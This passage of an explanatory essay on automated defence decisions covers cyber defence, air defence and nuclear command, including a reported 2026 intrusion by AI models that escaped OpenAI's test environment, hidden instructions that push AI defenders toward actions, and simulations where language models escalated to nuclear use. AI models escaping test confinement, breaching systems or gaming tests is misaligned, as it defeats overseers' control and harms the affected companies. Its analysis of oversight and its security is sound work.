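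Other limits do not depend on how the system classifies an aircraft. The Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the location and reach of the Patriot batteries. A corridor works even if a transponder fails, although an enemy who discovers the corridor may use it too. Criteria restricted to the weapons an enemy actually has would still rely on classification, but a friendly jet could match them in fewer ways.

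The mode should also depend on what is in the air. Hawley accepts near-autonomous fire against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, where requiring approval for each shot could let many missiles through. Over Iraq, by contrast, friendly flights vastly outnumbered incoming missiles. A commander could in principle switch modes as the mix of aircraft and missiles changes, provided that everyone who can release a launcher knows which mode is on. However, the Board expected future wars to bring missile and aircraft attacks at the same time. One setting for the whole battery would then be too crude, and crews would need to allow automatic fire in some parts of the sky but not others.

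## Cyber defence at the speed of automated attacks

Software that defends a computer network can have a separate setting for each action, unlike Patriot's automatic mode, which was mostly all or nothing. A company might let the software disconnect a laptop from the network immediately but require a person's approval before it shuts down the payroll system. The argument for delegation is the same as in air defence, but cyber defenders have better measurements of how fast attackers move. In July 2026, they dealt with an intrusion in which both sides used AI.

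### From alert to repair

Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment that gives an intruder control of her laptop. Her company has to detect the intrusion, investigate it, contain it and repair the damage.

Software does most of the detecting. Firewalls block suspicious connections, and programs on each computer report unusual behaviour to a central system that raises alerts. An analyst then works out whether an alert is a false alarm and, if it isn't, how far the intruder has got. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour collecting evidence before making any judgement. An AI agent can now collect much of this evidence, group related alerts, and close obvious false alarms with a recorded reason.

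Delegating investigation to AI carries some risk, even though investigation changes nothing on the network. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, point out that an AI-written search can expose private data, run up costs or mislead the analyst. In their design, the AI only proposes a search. Fixed checks then test which data the search would read and for what period, and a person approves sensitive searches. They present the design as plausible and do not claim that it has proved effective in live use.

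Containment stops the intruder from spreading, for example by isolating the laptop or disabling the employee's account. Companies have long automated some of this with playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that software runs when certain conditions hold. But many hold back from automating more because a wrong action disrupts the business. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, the head of one security start-up says, "When you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired." An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, says in the same article that companies could fully automate the response to known threats, but that some customers hesitate to let AI decide about unknown ones.

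Repair still depends heavily on people, who have to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, replace stolen passwords and rebuild damaged machines. Steve Durbin, head of the Information Security Forum, an industry association, writes in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that when systems go down, they stay down until people fix them. Durbin wants a human in the loop by default, but he accepts automated containment in the first few seconds of an attack.

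### How fast attackers move

Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder who controls one computer takes to move to another. The US security software vendor CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. CRN reports that the average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

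An analyst who needs most of an hour to collect evidence will therefore often be too late. If an AI agent has the evidence ready in two minutes and she takes another ten to judge it, she finishes 17 minutes ahead of the average intruder but still behind the fastest. The average may also overstate her chances, because a few slow intrusions can pull it well above the typical time.

Criminals often divide the work of an attack, with one group breaking in and another using the access, for instance to encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns.

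The 22-second hand-off is not enough to support Google Cloud's (2026) conclusion that traditional human-speed triage is obsolete. The hand-off became so short largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may not start work until later. Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and clean up before the second group begins working by hand, which makes sense only if they have some time to do so.

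Defenders take much longer. In Mandiant's cases, intruders were on the network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases, the median was 122 days. If nobody notices an intruder for two weeks, it hardly matters whether approving a response takes ten seconds or ten minutes. These figures come from vendors, and Mandiant's cover only intrusions serious enough for someone to call in investigators, so they leave out attacks that ordinary defences stopped at once.

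### The machine-speed dispute

In March 2026, at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, argued that AI has to fight AI because people cannot defend against AI attacks at scale. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports his claim that breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds.

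Thirty seconds is close to CrowdStrike's fastest case, but the average was about 60 times longer. His argument still applies to the fastest attacks, and other security chiefs at the conference agreed with much of it. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company takes people out of the loop where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. No detector is certain, so this presumably works only for narrow patterns that PayPal knows well. Emma Smith of Vodafone wanted to move people from in the loop to on the loop, because having them review everything won't scale.

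Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, rejects the claims that AI has brought attackers to machine speed and that only AI can stop them. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026), he lists attacks that spread by themselves long before AI agents existed. The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection grows to 100,000 in under two and a half minutes.

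Hutchins also argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are slower than ordinary programs, and that most criminals have no reason to build with them when they can buy a good attack tool as a service. He bases this on more than a decade of studying criminals' infrastructure, evidence that few outsiders can check. But Google's investigators partly agree. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

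None of this helps the case for human approval, and SQL Slammer if anything weakens it, since nobody could have approved responses to the worm one by one. In place of human approval, DeSousa wants AI that reacts to the attack. Hutchins prefers measures that are already in place when the attack starts, and says that none of them require AI. For example, if a company has already fixed the flaw that a worm exploits, it doesn't matter how fast the worm spreads.

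Hutchins's argument could be weaker against AI agents, which can try something else when an attack fails, whereas a worm repeats a fixed method. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. These results measure skill, not speed, so they don't support deSousa's 30-second figure, but they suggest that a defence designed against fixed programs may not be enough. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cites two 2026 benchmarks on which the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of exploitation tasks. It concludes that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing their basic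 nature.

Prevention also has to cover flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Mandiant estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Prompt patching cannot help during that week, but limiting what an intruder can reach from any one machine can. Those limits require neither AI nor a fast human decision.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

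In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was a group of AI models that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the intrusion lasted about four days, with two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. No human directed the models during the attack.

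AI found the first signs of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from noise, and that correlating several signals exposed the attack. The attack was hard to detect. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, reports for SANS, a security training organisation, that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. In Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face explains that the successful path was also hidden among thousands of failed ones.

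The AI system correlated the signals but did not raise the alert's severity, so it never called the staff on duty, according to Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, a vendor's commentary on Hugging Face's later account. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

This delay occurred because the alert was rated too low to wake an engineer, not because someone was slow to approve a response. Automatic containment, such as shutting down a server, might not have helped, because a company would normally trigger it only for alerts that the system rates as serious, and this one probably would not have qualified.

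Once the staff knew of the attack, they closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, removed its access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, all before OpenAI contacted them. Hugging Face credits AI with detecting and analysing the attack but doesn't claim that AI contained it, and it thanks the teams who worked around the clock. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that by the time OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its models had used, Hugging Face had already done so.

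AI was most useful for reconstructing the attack. AI agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events and identified the timeline and the stolen credentials in hours, which would usually have taken people days. But according to Lee, responders still could not distinguish benchmark code scattered across the systems from real malware. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies so it didn't have to decide which files were dangerous.

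The responders first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests, because a defender who submits attack code for analysis looks much like an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) likewise reports that the guardrails blocked malware analysis and incident response. Guardrails meant to stop attackers had slowed down the defenders, while the attacker faced no such restriction. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models, but it advises companies to have a vetted model of their own ready before an incident.

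Both sides of the machine-speed dispute can cite this case. AI made the defenders much faster at analysis, as deSousa would expect. But the repairs were ordinary, and Sophos' *when the attacker is an ai agent* argues, much as Hutchins does, that basic security still decides the outcome. Patching quickly would not have been enough on its own, since the attackers used previously unknown flaws, but tighter limits on what each machine could reach might have stopped them from spreading. People had days to respond, so the case is weak evidence about attacks that take seconds.

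### AI that fixes flaws before an attack

AI can also do preventive work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11. On average, each task cost about $152 and the systems took 45 minutes to submit a patch.

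These are impressive results at a price that most software companies could afford. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a patch that passes a competition's tests can still break something in a live system. The systems also didn't face an opponent who changed tactics.

The results make the disagreement between deSousa and Hutchins less clear-cut, because they show AI doing the kind of preventive work that Hutchins thinks companies can do without it. They also weaken the argument for taking people out of decisions. If an AI system finds a flaw before any attacker does, a programmer can spend a day reviewing the patch at little risk. Waiting is riskier if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and CRN reports that some experts want companies to consider installing urgent patches automatically. Events in 2024 showed how much damage a bad update can do.

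### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the Windows computers that ran its Falcon security software. The update contained new information about attackers' behaviour, which CrowdStrike distributed automatically to protect customers quickly. A mismatch between the update and the Falcon program made the computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

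CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not help most of the machines that had already crashed. Many could not run long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If each repair took only 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need more than two million hours of work. An action that looks reversible may therefore become irreversible if it disables the means of undoing it.

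The CrowdStrike outage shows how much damage a fast defensive error can do when thousands of organisations run the same software. No AI system made the decision that caused it, and the outage is not evidence of how often AI defenders make mistakes. If a company's own AI wrongly isolates a laptop, the problem is small, but a vendor's AI that makes the same wrong decision for every customer could cause a similar outage.

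An approval step would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage only if the reviewer had spotted the fault. CrowdStrike's automated checks had already passed the file, and a person reading it might well have passed it too. Releasing the update in stages would have been a better safeguard. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed, and the other customers would have waited an hour for the new protection. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these updates after the outage.

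### Matching authority to reversibility

Slankamenac in effect applies the reversibility test to each action an AI defender takes. The system can collect evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the network, or change who has access to what, and some actions should be off-limits to it. The table applies this principle to a company and to a power grid.

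| Action | What undoing it takes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collect logs about an alert | Nothing, though the search may expose private data | AI |
| Isolate one laptop | Reconnecting it | AI, with a person checking afterwards |
| Block an outside address for the whole company | Lifting the block, after some lost business | AI for a limited time, then a person |
| Disable an administrator's account | Restoring it, perhaps after locking out the people handling the attack | A person |
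| Isolate part of a substation's data network | Reconnecting it, after operators may have lost sight of equipment | AI within strict limits set beforehand |
| Shut down a power grid's control system | A long restart, with outages and damage that nobody can undo | A person |

Slankamenac suggests that managers decide which parts of the business can tolerate immediate action, accepting that 1–2% of the AI's actions may be wrong and that someone will have to reverse them by hand. This limit is stricter than it sounds. The software in the earlier worked comparison acted on only 2% of false alarms, but it took 47.5 correct actions and 19 wrong ones, so 29% of its actions were wrong. To bring that down to 2%, it could act on only about one of the 950 false alarms. A company therefore has to ask its vendor whether an error rate is a percentage of false alarms or of actions taken.

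The number of actions matters as well as the type. Isolating one laptop in a hospital is a nuisance, but isolating every computer in the emergency department within a minute could be dangerous, even though the software could undo each action. A cap on how many machines the software may isolate before a person reviews its actions would address this. It would also limit the damage if an attacker provoked the software into disconnecting healthy machines.

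Slankamenac also wants the limits built into the system's permissions. A developer can instruct an AI agent not to disable an administrator's account without approval, and it will probably comply. It is safer to withhold permission to disable the account until a person approves. The limit then works even if the agent misjudges the situation, whereas Patriot's restriction to missiles depended on the system identifying its targets correctly.

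### Limits for a power grid

The principle is hardest to apply to critical infrastructure, where both a delay and a mistake can cut off the electricity. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper from the Canadian series Balsillie Papers, give the example of a compromised substation that a defence system may have to isolate within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading through the grid. They call the mismatch between such deadlines and the time people need to authorise an action the "governance latency gap".

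Most cyber defence systems in use today follow fixed rules under tight constraints. Yazdinejad and colleagues regard fully agentic defence, in which AI chooses among responses without approval, as largely conceptual or at an early stage. They want governments to prepare for it now, because existing guidance from the G7, the OECD and the UN states general values but doesn't specify what a machine may do without approval. They propose four principles.

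People should decide in advance what an automated defence system may do on its own. An operator would write an "autonomy envelope" listing the permitted actions, how long each may last, the equipment the system must never touch, and what it should do if its sensors fail. In a power grid, the envelope might let the system filter network traffic but forbid it to change protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous.

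The system should also hand over to a person when certain thresholds are crossed. Yazdinejad and colleagues express this as a rule:

escalate if t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here, t is presumably how long the system has been acting alone and T is the limit on that time. The other terms use thresholds (the τ terms), set by the operator and regulator, for the system's confidence in its diagnosis, the estimated risk of the action and its effect on other organisations. Suppose the system is 97% confident that an attack is under way and the threshold is 95%. It may act if the response stays within the operator's own network, but if the response would cut a data link to a neighbouring utility, the last condition applies and the system must ask a person or switch to a mode with less authority.

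If the system has milliseconds to act and the operator needs minutes to respond, asking her amounts to choosing the fallback mode, so engineers have to decide in advance whether doing nothing or isolating the substation is safer. The system that is about to act may also produce the confidence and risk estimates. A confident misdiagnosis could then pass every test in the rule, leaving only the list of forbidden equipment to stop a harmful action.

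Independent auditors should be able to reconstruct each decision from protected logs that record what the system detected, which version of the model and policy it used, and what it did. Nobody can read an explanation during a decision that takes milliseconds, so transparency here mainly helps people who examine the record afterwards. Operators in different countries should also agree in advance on what their systems may do and how they will warn one another, since a neighbouring country could mistake an automatic shutdown for a hostile act.

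The paper suggests sensible measures of success, such as how often the system escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should. But it tests its principles only on an invented scenario. We don't yet know what thresholds a grid operator would choose or how many attacks and outages those thresholds would prevent.

### Disclosure that helps attackers

Defenders benefit from publishing their detection rules, which describe behaviour that should raise an alert. Other defenders can reuse the rules and point out gaps, but attackers can read them too. Elastic, a security vendor, publishes many of its rules. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it matched the stages of the attack to rules that customers could switch on. It says the rules already watch for those kinds of behaviour, though this is a vendor's claim made after the event.

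How much an attacker gains from knowing a rule depends on what it reveals. If the rule describes behaviour he can hardly avoid, such as moving from one machine to another, knowing it may not help him much. An exact threshold, like the bank's blocking score, is more useful to him. A company can therefore publish the kinds of behaviour it watches for and show the thresholds only to its auditor or regulator.

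Decoys depend on secrecy even more. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones, and any use of them is strong evidence of an intruder. A law requiring a company to publish its full defences would make these decoys worthless, but requiring it to describe the decoys to an inspector in confidence would preserve most of their value.

The same disagreement has arisen over AI models themselves. After the intrusion, Nvidia argued that defenders need open models that they can inspect and run on their own machines. Help Net Security reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that open access may in some cases help attackers more than defenders, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the question. Hugging Face's experience supports Nvidia's claim about what defenders need, but one successful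 investigation can't show how much attackers gain from the same models.

### Attacks on the overseer

Adding a person to a defence system gives attackers another target. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that most research examines whether oversight is effective and neglects whether it is secure. The study treats the overseer, her software and her communication channels as one system and looks for weaknesses in it.

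Ditz and colleagues start from the four things that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. An attacker could undermine her knowledge of the situation by falsifying what she sees, or her power to intervene by interfering with her controls. He could also threaten or bribe her, and an organisation might unknowingly hire someone who means to do harm. Defences include encrypting her communications, monitoring her systems for intrusion, training her to recognise manipulation and staging simulated attacks on the whole arrangement. Ditz and colleagues offer a way to find such weaknesses but don't estimate how often attackers exploit them.

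This doesn't make delegation safer by default. An AI defender reads emails, logs and web pages that an attacker may have written, and Slankamenac warns that instructions hidden in them could push it towards a particular action. If the overseer sees only the AI's summary of that material, the same deception may mislead them both, much as the Patriot command posts reinforced one another's error. She is a better check if she can see some of the original evidence and can stop the system using a control that the AI cannot alter.

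## Nuclear warning and the rule that people decide

Air-defence crews and network defenders hand decisions to machines because people are too slow. Nuclear commanders also have only minutes, yet most nuclear-armed states say that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The difference is that a fast decision to fire a Patriot interceptor may destroy the incoming missile, whereas fast nuclear retaliation does nothing to stop warheads already on their way.

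### From warning to launch

The United States has disclosed more about its procedure than other nuclear powers, though the details are secret. The table gives rough times, based on public accounts, for a missile fired from Russia at the United States.

| Step | Time after the enemy launch |
|---|---|
| Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | About 1 minute |
| Officers at NORAD, the US–Canadian air and missile warning command, judge whether the warning is credible | 3–5 minutes |
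| Commanders bring the president into a conference call | 5–8 minutes |
| Ground radars pick up the missiles | 10–15 minutes |
| The president chooses a response | By about 20 minutes |
| Officers send the coded order and crews launch missiles from their silos | By about 25 minutes |
| Warheads arrive | About 30 minutes |

After the briefing, the president would have six to 12 minutes to decide, by common estimates. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 12 minutes. If arranging the call still took eight minutes and launching took five, the president would have no time to decide.

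A mistaken nuclear launch is irreversible. A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile or destroy it on the way. The other side would probably retaliate before anyone could explain the error.

Waiting is much less dangerous than it seems, because the deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos, which an attack might destroy. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. A president who waits therefore risks losing part of the arsenal, which is far less serious than starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Under the earlier worked comparison, this difference means that faster decisions would be worth having only if they were almost never wrong.

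### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles rather than a local glitch. According to Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association, bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency airborne command post took off.

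Officers checked the screens against the satellites and radars that would have detected real launches, and found no sign of an attack. Data from a simulated attack had reached the live warning displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Several command centres had displayed the same attack, but all were repeating one computer's output.

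On 3 June 1980, the displays again showed a Soviet attack. This time the number of missiles kept changing, and different command posts saw different numbers. Duty officers checked with NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. Engineers later traced the fault to a failed computer chip in communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced the zeros with other digits.

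The fault returned three days later. A White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the computers had produced almost the same information as on 3 June. This time officers dealt with it without calling a threat assessment conference. Some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but the airborne command post stayed where it was.

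Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that he considered the situation very serious. He accepted that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead people. But he assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible action on ambiguous computer information, according to a declassified memo reported by Time. The forces' behaviour in these incidents fits his assurance. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible, so crews could do it on doubtful evidence while others checked the sensors.

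One famous story about these alarms is unreliable. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said that a call about a Soviet attack woke him and that he learned the alarm was false just before he was due to telephone the president. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. Notes made at the time by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, and published by the National Security Archive in 2020, cast doubt on whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it.

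### Petrov's report

The best-known Soviet false alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

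Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radars had detected nothing, although it was too early for them to confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on a satellite as missile exhaust. The public record depends heavily on what Petrov and a retired Soviet general said in the 1990s and later, so it is weaker than the American one.

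His job was to advise his superiors, and he could not have launched anything himself. They would still have had the radar data and their own doubts, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong. But his report did stop a machine's error from reaching them as a confirmed attack.

These cases are stronger support for independent evidence than for human judgement. In all of them, people had evidence that did not come from the faulty component, and Petrov also had an idea of what a real attack would look like. An automatic launch rule might have failed in 1979 if it had relied on the same displays, but it might have done as well as the officers if it had read the satellites and radars directly.

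These cases also tell us little about how often people would get it wrong, because a mistaken launch might have left no historians to record it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) makes a similar point about the norm against nuclear use, which may look robust because we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. Kimball counts three more US malfunctions in the months after November 1979. Together with the November 1979 alarm and Petrov's, that makes five alarms and no launches. Even if we ignore this selection effect and treat the alarms as independent, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of a mistaken launch as high as 45% per alarm. The true figure is surely far lower, but we think so because of the safeguards around the decision, not because of the count.

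### What states have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That is the American wording, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed it. The agreement is a political statement, with no treaty, inspections or penalty to enforce it.

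The United States also has a statute, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. In it, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. But the section creates no offence and cuts off no funding. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill that would have barred federal funding for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control.

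In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

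The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology.

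A state could oppose the resolution and still support human control. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. India repeated the principle at the UN on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

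A month later, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). This agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the 2024 statement, but it is looser because involvement may fall well short of control. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as saying Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

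Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but not mentioning AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Bessent's description on television is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment than the wording the US and Chinese governments released in 2024.

### Warning, planning and verification

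Most of these promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. They leave states free to use AI for detecting missiles, estimating what an enemy intends and drawing up the options a president will see. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation because of it, a human would still have made the decision.

Britain and France have gone further in the policy that the UN General Assembly quotes, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" appears to extend the promise to warning and advice. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also included early warning in their call for human control, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons*.

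There is a good argument for using AI in early warning. If software shortened NORAD's assessment by two minutes, the president would have two more minutes to think. It might also detect that a reported attack resembled a known fault. But it would be dangerous for one system to combine the satellite and radar data into a single score. An officer could then see agreement between two sources without knowing that the same model had interpreted both, and would lose the check that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. AI would be safer if it assessed each source separately and officers saw the raw readings beside its conclusions.

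No nuclear attack has occurred since missiles and warning satellites came into use, so a model cannot learn from real examples. Designers have to use simulations and false alarms instead. A high score on simulated attacks would not show how the system would handle a real one, and an enemy would have strong reason to attack in an unfamiliar way.

Verification is harder still. Satellites can photograph silos, but they can't tell whether a person or a program authorises a launch. Even inspectors who had read the code could not be sure that nobody changed it the next day. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes proposals that rely on hardware, such as physically separating launch systems from networks that run AI, sending data through one-way links and requiring two mechanical keys. Inspectors could check a key more easily than a neural network, but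 they would need access to some of a state's most secret sites, and they could not tell whether the officers turning the keys were merely following a machine's recommendation.

### Perimeter and the case for automation

The strongest case for automating part of the nuclear decision is that an enemy might try to kill the people who would make it. If a state's leaders die before they can give an order, its surviving missiles may be useless. An enemy who believes this has a reason to strike first, which guaranteed retaliation would remove.

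The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, called Perimeter, which began operating in the mid-1980s. The most detailed accounts come from former Soviet officers and American researchers who interviewed them. In a crisis, leaders could activate the system. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks and radiation, and for a loss of contact with the military leadership. If it found both, launch authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

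On these accounts, Perimeter was not fully automatic, although it is often called a "dead hand". Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it. People therefore had to act twice, once to activate the system and once to launch. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but its current design is not public.

Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. He would have less reason to fire before the warheads arrived. So automating part of the retaliation can give people more time to decide whether to launch.

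In 2019, the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", an AI system that could detect an attack, decide on the response and direct American forces under instructions set beforehand. Hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles, they wrote, could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order. Their argument assumes that the president might be dead or out of reach, and doesn't depend on the machine making wiser decisions than the president would.

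Critics replied that the United States already has other answers to this problem. Its submarines would survive a first strike, airborne command posts can relay orders, and the law settles who succeeds the president. Britain leaves the choice to people. The prime minister writes letters by hand in advance, and submarine commanders open them if the state appears to have been destroyed. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and favoured using AI widely, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

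An automatic system would also have to distinguish an attack from events that resemble one. An accidental explosion at a weapons site combined with a communications failure could meet the same conditions as a strike on the capital. Each extra condition makes a false launch less likely but also gives the enemy another way to prevent retaliation for a real attack. Perimeter's designers left the final judgement to the crew, which avoids a purely mechanical launch but makes retaliation less certain.

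Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a system can only deter an enemy that knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. If a state publicised such a system, an adversary might try to disable or imitate it. The case for automation is strongest for a state with few survivable weapons and fragile communications, and weak for the United States as long as its submarines stay hard to find.

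### Language models as leaders

Researchers have used crisis simulations to study how language models reason about nuclear weapons. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models control invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models tested are now long out of date.

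Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

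| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs a correction because both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, in which Payne's program replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's own decisions were still very dangerous, since it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

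GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

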